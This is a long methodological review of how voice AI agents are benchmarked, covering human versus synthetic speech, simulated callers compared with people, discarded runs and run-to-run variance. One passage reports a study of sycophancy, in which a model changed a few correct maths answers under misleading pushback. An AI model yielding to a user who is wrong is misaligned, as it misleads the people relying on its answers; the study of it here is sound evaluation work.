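The best evidence comes from tests that keep the words the same and change only the voice. The largest such test is in *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025). Gosai, Vuong and colleagues collected 452 unscripted conversations from 47 speakers. Every model receives the same earlier conversation and answers the last turn. For 385 of the conversations, they also transcribed the human turns with a speech recogniser and had a synthesiser read the transcripts. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model's answer met every requirement.

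| Model | Answers in | Human voice | Synthetic voice | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Text | 55.6% | 56.6% | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 47.5% | 49.1% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | Text | 41.6% | 42.9% | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | Text | 27.3% | 28.1% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 26.0% | 27.8% | +1.8 |
| GPT Realtime | Text | 24.2% | 29.4% | +5.2 |
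| GPT-4o Mini Audio Preview | Text | 15.8% | 17.9% | +2.1 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | Speech | 24.4% | 23.6% | −0.8 |
| GPT Realtime | Speech | 20.5% | 20.0% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini Audio Preview | Speech | 14.0% | 13.8% | −0.3 |

All seven models that answered in text did better with the synthetic voice, by 2 points on average, or 7.5% of their original scores. The gain was largest in conversations where the speaker changed their mind mid-sentence or revised an earlier request. The three models that answered in speech did slightly worse. Gosai and colleagues suggest that these models' training may suit human input, but the drops were one, two and three conversations out of 385, which chance could easily produce.

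The ranking mostly held. GPT Realtime moved from sixth to fourth among the models answering in text, passing two models that had been within about 3 points of it. A synthetic voice seems reliable enough to distinguish Gemini 3 Pro from GPT Realtime, but not to rank systems a few points apart.

The true effect of the voice may be smaller than these gains. The recogniser probably dropped some hesitations and unclear words, so the synthetic version had tidier text as well as a clearer voice. The speakers also talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model failed, so some conversations may be in the set because of something in the recording, such as a mumbled word, that the synthetic version would remove.

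In *TELEVAL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with casual remarks in Chinese. They gave five models recordings of the same words spoken by people and by a synthesiser. The synthetic voice raised two scores and lowered three, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. The top three models kept their order and the bottom two swapped places, but those two had been only 0.02 points apart with human speech. Li and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the two kinds of audio equivalent, particularly where emotion matters.

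A smaller test concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, had three people record 100 maths questions that a synthesiser had also read. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio answered 95.0% correctly with the synthetic voice and 95.7% with the human ones. When a misleading follow-up pushed it to reconsider, it changed 2 of its 95 correct answers with the synthetic voice (2.1%) and 3 of 287 with the human voices (1.0%), so the difference between the two rates rests on only five changed answers.

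None of these tests scored timing, and the models received each turn as a finished recording. No published study appears to have run a paired test of this kind on full-duplex conversation. The nearest evidence comes from the July 2026 Full-Duplex-Bench runs, in which PersonaPlex spoke during a larger share of natural pauses than synthetic ones, by about 11 percentage points with one voice and 8 with the other. Natural pauses may well be harder to recognise, but the two sets of clips also differ in their words and pause lengths.

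### Recordings with real hesitations

Two recent benchmarks test full-duplex systems on human speech only. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), Lin, Chen and colleagues gave 12 speakers a situation and asked them to make the request in their own words. The speakers included people with Korean and Russian backgrounds, and nearly all used a built-in microphone. After each of the 100 recordings, the test harness plays up to 30 seconds of background sound from the speaker's room instead of digital silence.

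Besides fillers and pauses, Lin and colleagues labelled three other kinds of disfluency:

- Hesitation: a filler combined with a repetition.
- False start: the speaker abandons one request for another.
- Self-correction: the speaker changes a detail, such as the destination.

Many requests need a chain of tool calls, for example a flight search followed by a booking that uses the flight number from the search. To pass, a system has to call exactly the expected tools with the right details. The tools are simulated and respond instantly, so a slow search can't affect the timing.

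| System (2026) | Passed | Passed with a pause | Passed with a self-correction | Started before the caller finished | Replied aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime-1.5 | 60% | 56% | 59% | 14% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 54% | 50% | 35% | 19% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash native audio | 49% | 44% | 47% | 14% | 92% |
| Cascade (Whisper, GPT-4o, OpenAI speech synthesis) | 45% | 44% | 18% | 33% | 100% |
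| Grok voice agent | 43% | 33% | 29% | 26% | 94% |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 41% | 33% | 35% | 48% | 96% |

The timing of a correction can affect how a model responds. In one request, the caller asked for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changed this to Milan on June 3. Gemini 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.3 seconds before the caller had finished. The cascade also searched for Rome, because its recogniser had settled on the first version of the sentence. Only gpt-realtime-1.5 got both corrections right and gave a correct reply. If a synthesiser read the same words without the caller's delays, Gemini might receive "Milan" before it searched, and the test would not reveal the fault.

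The scores for each type of disfluency are based on few recordings. Lin and colleagues count 21 scenarios with a self-correction, but the published percentages fit only 17, of which gpt-realtime-1.5 passed 10 and the cascade 3. Pass rates varied more by task than by type of disfluency. gpt-realtime-1.5 passed between 56% and 70% of requests depending on the disfluency, but 96% of the finance requests and only 31% of the housing ones. The study has no fluent or synthetic version of each request for comparison, so it can't show how many failures the disfluencies caused.

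### Actors performing scripts

The HumDial challenge, part of the 2026 speech-processing conference ICASSP, used professional actors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge*, object to the usual method of laying one audio track over another, because it places interruptions at arbitrary moments. People tend to interrupt where it makes sense, such as when the other person hesitates.

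For the full-duplex track, the language model DeepSeek wrote dialogues with interruptions, backchannels and asides. Actors then performed them in Chinese and English, with each voice on its own channel. The recordings contain more than 100 hours of speech, including 5,000 test cases in nine situations.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describe a total score with three parts. The interruption score, worth 40%, is the share of interruptions the system responded to. The rejection score, also worth 40%, is the share of cases in which the system rightly waited through a pause or ignored a backchannel, another speaker or a remark to someone else. A score for delay makes up the remaining 20%.

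| System | Interruption | Rejection | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie_asr (challenge winner) | 79.3 | 72.2 | 1.26 s | 76.6 |
| Badcat (second place) | 89.7 | 57.8 | 1.63 s | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79.8 | 36.5 | 1.30 s | 62.3 |
| Freeze-Omni | 29.6 | 50.2 | 2.58 s | 43.8 |
| Moshi | 35.4 | 22.8 | 2.88 s | 34.5 |

These results can't be compared directly with tests on synthetic speech. Freeze-Omni responded to more of the synthetic interruptions in Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 than Moshi did, while Moshi did slightly better in HumDial. HumDial's human voices could explain the difference, but it also has different interruptions, a second language and a different model as judge.

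Acted speech is human but not spontaneous. Actors speak words written by a language model and know how each sentence ends, so their hesitations are performed. Acted emotion may also be easier to recognise than the irritation of a customer trying to stay polite. In the challenge's other track, which tested emotional understanding, the top three teams averaged at least 4.76 out of 5 for following and explaining the speakers' emotions.

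The timing advantage may also disappear during testing, because the actors timed their interruptions to a scripted partner rather than to the system being tested.

### A paired test for one harness

Synthetic speech is cheap and easy to edit. A tester can change "August 7" to "August 8" without asking a speaker to record the line again. A live simulation also needs a voice that can say lines the model simulating the caller has just written, which prerecorded speech can't do.

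OpenAI strongly prefers human recordings for WALK because they best represent real voices, accents, microphones and surroundings, but it accepts synthetic ones as a fallback. The sample recordings that come with WALK are synthetic, which reflects how much easier synthetic recordings are to produce and share.

A tester who relies on a synthetic caller could measure what it costs. First, about 20 people would carry out the harness's scenarios with a voice system, in their own words and on their own phones. A transcriber would write down every word, "um" and restart, and the length of each pause. The tester would then prepare four versions of each of the callers' turns:

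| Version | Words | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| A | As spoken | The original recording |
| B | The same | The same person reading the transcript |
| C | The same, with the original pause lengths | A synthetic copy of that person's voice, replayed in the same room into the same phone |
| D | The same, without the hesitations | The harness's standard voice and sound effects |

The difference between A and B is the effect of speaking spontaneously, and the difference between B and C is mostly the effect of the synthesiser. The step from C to D adds the harness's own choices, such as its voices and artificial noise. Testing only A and D would show whether scores differ, but not what to fix.

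The harness would load the conversation up to a given turn and play one version of that turn, so that its words always fit the preceding conversation. OpenAI's guide already describes this approach for single requests, with the earlier turns supplied as text. For interruptions, the harness would wait until the system had been talking for a set time and then play the same interruption in each version. It would run the versions in random order and record task completion, replies during pauses, response latency and yield latency. Playing version A twice would show how much scores change when the voice stays the same.

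The number of turns determines how small a difference the test can detect. If switching voices changes the result for 20% of turns, about equally in both directions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points with 100 turns and about 5 with 300. Detecting effects as small as those in *Audio MultiChallenge* would take nearly 2,000 turns, unless repeated runs of each turn reduced the noise.

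The tester should run the test on at least three systems and decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. If every system gains about the same from the synthetic voice, the tester can still use the harness to rank them and can subtract the gain to estimate their scores with people. If one system gains much more than the others, no single correction will work, and comparisons between close competitors will need human recordings.

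## Simulated callers compared with people

A simulated caller can sound convincing without behaving like a customer. It may recite every detail at once, politely accept a wrong answer, or stay on the line long after a person would have hung up. Any of these can change whether the system under test succeeds.

### People in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with people in text conversations. They replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, the text benchmark from which τ-Voice descends, with 451 people in the United States, who typed to an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people worked through 165 airline and retail tasks. Then 31 language models played the customer with the same agent.

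Each model gets a score on the User-Sim Index, which averages six parts, each out of 100:

- Style: the length, politeness and variety of messages
- Information: how much the customer reveals, and how early
- Clarification: doubt, questions and pushback
- Reaction to errors: frustration, accusations and changes of approach
- Outcomes: whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people
- Ratings: whether the model rates the agent as people do

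The four parts on behaviour compare the model's average for each habit (M) with the average for people (H):

Score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

A polite word appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, so GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness. It scores only 7 for short messages, because 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
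|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index of the 31. The score of 92.7 for people measures how closely the three groups agreed with one another, so it is the practical ceiling. UserLM-8B did worse than the general models even though its developers trained it specifically to imitate users.

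In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote two full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. In another task, the agent found the wrong reservation. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation.

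Such habits make the agent's job easier. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. It succeeded less often with the specialised simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those simulators' trouble following the instructions for their role.

People were also harsher than GPT-5.1 in judging how the agent came across. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by more than half the length of the scale. But of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check, people considered 71% successful. Zhou and colleagues take this as a weakness of the check, though some people may have missed the error because they couldn't compare the final database with the expected one.

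The human conversations are tidier than real customer service calls because the participants were playing a role, and a language model discarded conversations in which they played it badly. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model also discarded 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The score for reacting to errors is rough too, because the software counts words such as "useless" anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

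Asking the model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and get frustrated after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it showed less emotion than before and expressed doubt in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### From typing to speaking

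In τ-Voice and EVA-Bench, a text model writes the caller's lines, so its choices about what to reveal and how to react to a mistake probably carry over to voice. Bogavelli and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 as EVA-Bench's caller partly because of Zhou and colleagues' findings on realism. τ-Voice's caller, GPT-4.1, was not among the 31 models Zhou and colleagues tested, and it is already prompted to hold details back.

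The style scores carry over less well to speech, since people don't speak the way they type. The participants could also see some of the agent's tool activity on screen, which a phone caller can't. The index doesn't cover mishearing, interruptions or silence, and Dialpad's audit of τ-Voice showed how much a simulated caller's timing can differ from its settings. An index of 76 in text therefore can't be used to estimate how lifelike the same model would be on the phone.

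Lee and colleagues tracked how quickly callers revealed the details of their goals in spoken conversations. By the third turn, the speech model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had given 70% of the details and SpokenUS had given 49%. SpokenUS was closer to the gradual pattern in recordings of people. Telling Qwen to give only one or two details per turn made almost no difference.

When PersonaPlex played the caller, it conveyed every required detail in only 6% of conversations. It repeatedly took the assistant's role. For example, when playing a hotel guest called Rachel, it opened by asking how it could help with the booking. PersonaPlex may still be useful for studying timing, but it can't yet be relied on to carry out a caller's task.

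Simulated callers may forget different things than people do. Of SpokenUS's omissions, 82% were questions it should have asked, such as asking for a hotel's phone number, and most of these came after the conversation had moved to a second subject. A person is more likely to have misplaced the order number. In τ-Voice, simulated callers forget that kind of detail only if the scenario calls for it, as with Mei Patel's email address.

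Patience is the least studied of these habits. EVA-Bench's caller has instructions to hang up after at least five turns without progress, or when the agent reports an error in processing the request. The caller is also set to wait through 15 seconds of silence before speaking again. Many people would say "hello?" well before that, and many would try again after an error message. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure when people gave up, so their index can't show whether five turns is realistic.

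### Comparing whole sets of conversations

The behaviour scores in the User-Sim Index compare averages, so 165 nearly identical callers could score well if they matched the average person. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares distributions instead. Its framework, realsim, reduces about 1,000 real text conversations with chatbots, covering 16 subjects, to short task descriptions. A simulated user then attempts each task with a chatbot. Software labels both sets of conversations for the user's intent, feedback, emotions, personal details, knowledge, message length, language and errors.

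For labels such as the type of feedback, realsim uses the total variation distance between the real distribution P and the simulated one Q:

Distance = ½ Σ |P − Q|

As a made-up example, suppose 70% of real messages contain no feedback, 20% a complaint and 10% praise, while the figures for simulated messages are 50%, 5% and 45%. The differences are 20, 15 and 35 points, so the distance is 35 points. At least 35% of the simulated messages would need a different label for the two sets to match.

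Liu and colleagues tested seven simulators and found that simulated users generally gave more praise, revealed more about themselves and expressed more joy than real users. GPT-4o-mini wrote 418 to 524 words per conversation, depending on its persona, compared with 150 for real users and 90 for UserLM. These results can't show whether simulated users are more patient than real ones, because realsim includes only real conversations in which the user took at least four turns, and so excludes people who gave up after two.

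In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sort descriptions of users' behaviour into 500 clusters and compare how often real and simulated users fall into each. They measure the behaviours a simulator misses separately from those it adds. As a baseline, they compare two groups of real users with similar goals. On coding tasks, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.028 between the two real groups and 0.246 between real users and the closest of 24 simulators.

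A simulator can resemble people in one setting and not in another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate users, scored about the same as the best simulators on Mehri and colleagues' coding tasks (0.247), but only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index. Playing a customer requires more than sounding like a user, because the model has to keep to a private goal and get names and codes right. A harness builder should therefore check how closely a simulator resembles people on the harness's own tasks. Mehri and colleagues also found that mixing two simulators with complementary habits came closer to real users than either did alone, so a harness could use several different models for its callers.

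### Telling real from simulated

A tester can also train a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones, then measure how well it separates new messages. This can reveal differences that a preselected list of habits would miss. The usual score is the AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) did this for a simulated user of conversational search, where someone looks for information by chatting in text. With an ordinary prompt, AutoSim's messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for people, and the classifier scored 0.88. The best of four prompting methods lowered the score only to 0.84, while training the model on real messages lowered it to 0.45. The "real users" were the organisers of a search competition, who wrote the conversations for it, so they may not represent the public.

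Three people also tried to pick out the human in 30 pairs. They were right 28 to 30 times when AutoSim had an ordinary prompt, but only 4 to 11 times with the trained version. Guessing would give about 15, and 4 is so far below that that at least one of them must have noticed a difference and taken the model for the person. This contradicts Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that people couldn't tell the trained version from a person.

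Similarly, ten human raters gave SpokenUS's conversations 4.06 out of 5 and recordings of real people only 3.67. SpokenUS scored higher on voice, conversational flow and spoken behaviour. Lee and colleagues point out that the human recordings were of telephone quality and that nearly half the conversations came from South Africa, so the accents may have been unfamiliar to the raters. The people in the recordings also varied more in how they played the customer. Raters seem to reward clear sound and consistent behaviour, and a simulated caller can have more of both than a person. A high rating is therefore good evidence that a simulated caller isn't jarring, but weak evidence that it's as difficult to deal with as a person.

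An agent's score can depend heavily on which simulated caller is used. Lee and colleagues compared how accurately an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini recorded the callers' details. When the agent read the callers' words as text, it scored 86.8 with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B as the caller and 73.8 with SpokenUS. When it relied on speech recognition, the scores fell by 3.7 and 24.3 points, respectively. SpokenUS is therefore the harder test, but Lee and colleagues didn't run the same agent with live human callers, so we don't know whether it is also the more accurate one.

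### A realistic caller and a correct ranking

Testers want simulated callers to estimate how well a system will serve people and to rank several systems correctly. AutoSim's results separate these two purposes. Zerhoudi and colleagues used it to rank twelve search systems and compared its ranking with one based on relevance judgments from NIST, the American standards institute. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66 for the 2023 test collection and 0.91 for both 2024 and 2025. Making the simulated user more realistic didn't change these values.

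The realism of the simulated queries affected the estimates of search quality. On the 2024 collection, queries from people averaged 0.016 on nDCG, a measure of search quality from 0 to 1. Queries from AutoSim with an ordinary prompt averaged 0.136 higher than people's. A prompt for short queries reduced the difference to 0.087, and the trained version reduced it to 0.014, which chance could explain. People's queries found nothing relevant on 86% of turns, but the ordinary version's queries found something relevant on 57% of those turns. If a company required a score of 0.05 for launch, testing with the ordinary version would have led it to launch a search system that failed most of its users. On the easier 2023 collection, none of the versions had a detectable bias.

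An unrealistic caller could rank voice systems incorrectly in a way the ranking test would not reveal. In that test, the search systems worked from the competition's own conversations and AutoSim only rated the passages they found, so its unrealistic messages could not affect the order. In a voice harness, the caller's words and timing influence everything the system does. A system that handles half-finished requests badly could rank first with a simulated caller who gives everything at once, but several places lower with people.

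Simulated callers may not rank agents the way people do. In results that Artificial Analysis published in November 2026, the ranking of eight systems on τ-Voice's tasks had almost no relation to their ranking with human callers (a rank correlation of 0.07), although the tasks and scoring also differed. Zhou and colleagues tested only one agent with people, so they can't say whether simulators rank agents correctly. They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

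### Fifty plausible calls

Bogavelli and colleagues had seven reviewers read and listen to 50 of EVA-Bench's airline conversations. The reviewers judged whether a real customer would plausibly say what the simulated caller said, whether the voice sounded human and whether the caller kept to its goal. All 50 conversations passed on all three criteria.

Even with no failures in 50 conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. The result also covers only one of EVA-Bench's three domains. The reviewers probably saw only conversations that had passed the harness's automatic checks, which reject 12.0% of trials across all domains, mostly because the caller strayed from its goal. At that rate, the chance that 50 unchecked conversations would contain no such errors is about 1 in 600.

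The bigger gap is that plausibility applies to a single conversation. A customer who calmly spells her name, accepts the first offer and says thank you is plausible, so 50 such customers in a row would all pass. The review can't show whether enough callers were confused, angry or in a hurry, or whether systems do as well with real customers as with simulated ones. It also didn't include recordings of people, so we can't know how the reviewers would have rated them. SpokenUS's results suggest that real customers might not have scored 100%.

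### When the caller gets it wrong

EVA-Bench uses three checks to decide which conversations to rerun. Software confirms that the call ended properly, a language model looks for five kinds of caller error, and an audio model checks that the caller pronounced names and codes correctly. Bogavelli and colleagues break down 714 trials in which the language model found an error by kind of error, and 42.4% of these trials had at least two kinds.

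| Caller error | Share of flagged trials |
|---|---|
| Hung up too early | 63.9% |
| Broke its decision rules | 52.9% |
| Left out information the agent needed | 28.6% |
| Asked for changes outside its goal | 1.3% |
| Repeated a request the agent had completed | 0% |

A simulated caller hangs up too early if, for example, it gives the agent a vital detail and ends the call in the same turn, which leaves the agent no time to act on it. Without a check for this error, the test would have counted the failure as the agent's.

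τ-Voice has no such check before scoring, so its evidence comes from the 91 failed calls that raters reviewed afterwards. Ray and colleagues divided these into two groups, and the raters traced 79% of the failures in one and 90% in the other to the agent. The overall count of 77 out of 91 implies that the groups were about the same size, roughly 45 calls each, so chance could account for the difference between them.

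The agent therefore caused most failures, but the caller caused enough to affect scores. xAI's model failed 62% of the tasks in realistic audio. If the caller caused 15% of those failures, as in the reviewed sample, caller errors would account for about 9 percentage points, more than the gap between xAI and OpenAI. The sample wasn't random, so this estimate is rough. Reviewing failures also misses cases where the caller made the task too easy and the agent passed when it shouldn't have.

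### What discarding runs does to a score

EVA-Bench reasonably discards runs in which the simulated caller makes a mistake, because its expected database is only valid if the caller follows the decision rules. But callers may make more mistakes in calls that are already going badly. An agent that repeats itself or misses a spelled name makes the call longer, which gives the caller more chances to lose track. Discarding those calls raises the agent's score.

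Suppose an agent would complete 60 of 100 runs with a faultless caller, including only 3 of the 12 that the harness discards for caller errors. It completes 57 of the remaining 88, so its score is 65% instead of 60%. Rerunning the discarded scenarios doesn't remove the bias, because the harness repeats each one until the caller makes no errors. The bias also distorts comparisons between systems if one confuses the caller more than the others do.

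Some of the discarded calls contain behaviour that people also show, such as hanging up early, leaving things out and accepting offers they had meant to refuse. Discarding these calls is right when testing whether an agent can do its job if the caller does theirs, but it removes some of the hardest calls from an estimate of how many customers will get what they wanted.

A tester can reduce this problem by publishing how many runs they discarded for each system and why. They can also report the score twice, counting every discarded run first as a failure and then as a success. In the example, the range is 57% to 69%, so the tester could not safely conclude that a rival that scored 63% is worse.

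## Why repeated runs differ and how many are needed

Two runs of the same scenario can end differently even if the simulated caller follows its instructions both times. For example, the two Clean runs of gpt-realtime-1.5 on τ-Voice's retail tasks scored about 7 percentage points apart. A tester who doesn't know how much scores vary between repeated runs could easily mistake a gap like that for an improvement.

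### Where the differences come from

The most obvious reason repeated runs differ is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a snippet of sound), then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a live simulation, both the system and the caller do this. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. In EVA-Bench, the cascade with Gemini 3 Flash ran at zero, while the cascades with Gemma models ran at 1.0.

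Even at temperature zero, a model on a shared server may give different outputs for the same input. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes several customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model outputs. Neither τ-Voice nor EVA-Bench measures this effect separately.

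Network delay also varies. In a test of live dictation services, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that the wait for the final text changed by up to 320 ms when the runs were repeated. *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human-Robot Conversation* (2026) gives an average latency of 690 ms for OpenAI's Realtime service and 739 ms for Gemini Live, with standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) of 389 and 593 ms. Only part of that spread comes from the network, because the models also take longer to produce some replies than others. A long network delay can still be steady. Popoca Moran and colleagues describe GPT-Live's 1.37-second transport delay as nearly constant.

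Chunk boundaries can enlarge a small delay. A sound that arrives 10 ms too late for one 200 ms tick is not processed until the next. Voice activity detection has a similar effect, since a system that waits for half a second of silence will treat pauses of 0.49 and 0.51 seconds differently.

Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so two runs a month apart may test different systems. Bogavelli and colleagues warn that EVA-Bench's results may vary between versions of the commercial services it tests. Updates to the services behind the simulated caller may also change the results.

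Finally, a language model acting as judge may rate the same conversation differently each time. *InteractionBench* reduces this problem by judging each of its long conversations three times and passing an answer if at least two of the three verdicts are passes.

### How a small delay grows

Mei Patel's call about the jigsaw is an example of how these sources can combine. At 67.8 seconds, Google's model had said "Which would you like to do fir" when the caller interrupted with "Jigsaw first." If the system's turn had reached the harness 0.6 seconds later, the added delay would have been about one standard deviation of Gemini Live's latency in the robot study.

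1. At 67.8 seconds, the text would have reached only about "Which would you li", so the caller's model might have decided to wait.
2. The question would have ended at about 68.6 seconds, before the next check. The caller would then have waited for a second of silence and given an ordinary answer.
3. In the log that Ray and colleagues published, the simulated phone line lost a piece of the caller's audio at 67.8 seconds, just as "Jigsaw first" began. With the delay, that loss would have fallen in a silence, and the system would have received the whole answer.
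4. In the real call, the system said nothing for five seconds after the interruption. With a complete answer and no overlap, it might have replied at once, and the rest of the call would have moved forward by several seconds. The caller's aside at 82 seconds ("Give me a moment") would then have landed on a different sentence.

The scorer would also have counted one fewer interruption and possibly one fewer missed response. The real call failed because the system made only one of the four database changes the task required. The delayed call might also have failed, perhaps for other reasons.

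Repeated runs can differ just as widely for agents that don't use speech. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate office software and resets the software to the same state before every run. One model's score on a single task still ranged from 0 to 0.679. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to path dependence, meaning that each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one.

### The same audio, the same decisions or the same rate

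Testers may want a repeated test to reproduce the audio, the system's decisions or only its success rate.

Popoca Moran and colleagues used recordings for their caller so that each line would sound identical in every run. A person never says a sentence the same way twice, and they expected that variation to be as large as the differences they wanted to measure. In 6 of the caller's 40 turns, fixed rules choose the next recording based on what the agent has just said. The caller adds no randomness of its own, but it can still play different lines in two runs if the agent's replies differ.

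Identical decisions are harder to get, because the model, software, hardware and random choices all have to stay the same. Testers can sometimes manage this with an open model on their own computer, but a hosted service rarely gives outsiders enough control. Repeating a run exactly is useful for debugging, since a tester can change one thing and see exactly what effect it has.

A rate is stable when about the same share of runs passes each time, even if individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on the same tests. The agent's overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 changed between runs. A tester could therefore rely on the overall score to choose between two agents, but could not rely on a single run to tell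 whether a particular scenario works.

Reusing a seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, removes only some of the differences between runs. In τ-Voice, the seed fixes when noises and lost audio occur, so every system faces the same audio problems. But it doesn't fix what the system or the caller says, so the same noise may cover a name in one run and a silence in the next. Ray and colleagues write that only the variation in language models' output prevents full reproducibility. But network timing can also prevent it, since it can change the tick in which a sound arrives.

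### How much of the variation comes from the judge

For four of EVA-Bench's systems, Bogavelli and colleagues ran all 213 scenarios five times and had the judge rate each conversation three times. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) came from differences between scenarios, between runs of the same scenario, and between ratings of the same run.

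On measures that need a judge, differences between runs accounted for 40.4 to 80.4% of the variance and the judge for 5.5 to 37.5%. These are the shares for GPT-Realtime-1.5:

| Measure | Scenario | Run | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 42.4% | 57.6% | Not used |
| Turn-taking | 15.0% | 85.0% | Not used |
| Faithfulness | 41.9% | 40.4% | 17.7% |
| Conversation progression | 19.0% | 54.4% | 26.6% |
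| Conciseness | 26.4% | 42.0% | 31.6% |
| Speech fidelity | 0.0% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

Bogavelli and colleagues write that results consistently varied more between runs than between scenarios, though faithfulness is a narrow exception here. The turn-taking row matters most for full-duplex testing. A call's scenario is a very poor predictor of how good its timing will be, so a single call is weak evidence about timing.

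The judge accounted for 31.6% of the variation in GPT-Realtime-1.5's conciseness scores, but the scores varied so little that this share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rating the same conversations again would therefore reduce the uncertainty less than holding new ones.

Bogavelli and colleagues interpret the differences between runs as genuine behaviour of the model under test. But the caller's wording and the network delay also change from run to run, and the analysis can't separate their effects from the system's variation. They warn in the paper's introduction that when a simulated caller varies between runs, its variation looks like the agent's. A tester could remove the caller's variation by restoring a conversation to the same point 20 times and playing the same recording of the next turn each time. Any remaining variation would come from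 the system, its servers and the network.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures summarise repeated runs:

- pass@1 is the share of all runs that pass.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a scenario passes, averaged over scenarios.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs of a scenario pass, averaged over scenarios.

A customer usually makes one call, so pass@1 is closest to what customers experience. pass@k measures what the system can do at its best, and pass^k measures how dependable it is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only pass@1, often from a single run.

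EVA-Bench reports all three figures for GPT-Realtime-1.5's accuracy over five runs. The last column shows what these figures would be if every scenario had the same 46.7% chance of passing.

| Measure | EVA-Bench | Equal chances | Calculation for equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.467 | 0.467 | |
| pass@5 | 0.710 | 0.957 | 1 − (1 − 0.467)⁵ |
| pass^5 | 0.283 | 0.022 | 0.467⁵ |

The system failed all five runs in 29% of scenarios. If every scenario had the same chance of failure, that figure would be only about 4%. Some scenarios are therefore much harder for this system than others, and a caller with one of the harder problems can't expect to succeed just by calling again.

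The figure of 0.283 is probably too high, however. Bogavelli and colleagues calculate pass^5 by raising each scenario's observed pass rate to the fifth power and averaging the results. This overestimates reliability when there are few runs. Suppose a scenario's true chance of passing is 50%. The chance of five passes in a row is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. But in five runs, the scenario will sometimes pass three, four or five times by luck, and the fifth power gives those lucky results great weight:

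Average = [5 × 0.2⁵ + 10 × 0.4⁵ + 10 × 0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁵ + 1] ÷ 32 = 0.11

The method's estimate would therefore average 11%, more than three times the true value. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also runs each task five times and raises the observed rate to a power, so its estimates have the same bias.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by counting the tasks that pass every run. EVA-Bench doesn't report this count, but its three figures imply that GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed all five runs in about 19 to 27% of scenarios. The model is therefore somewhat less reliable than 0.283 suggests.

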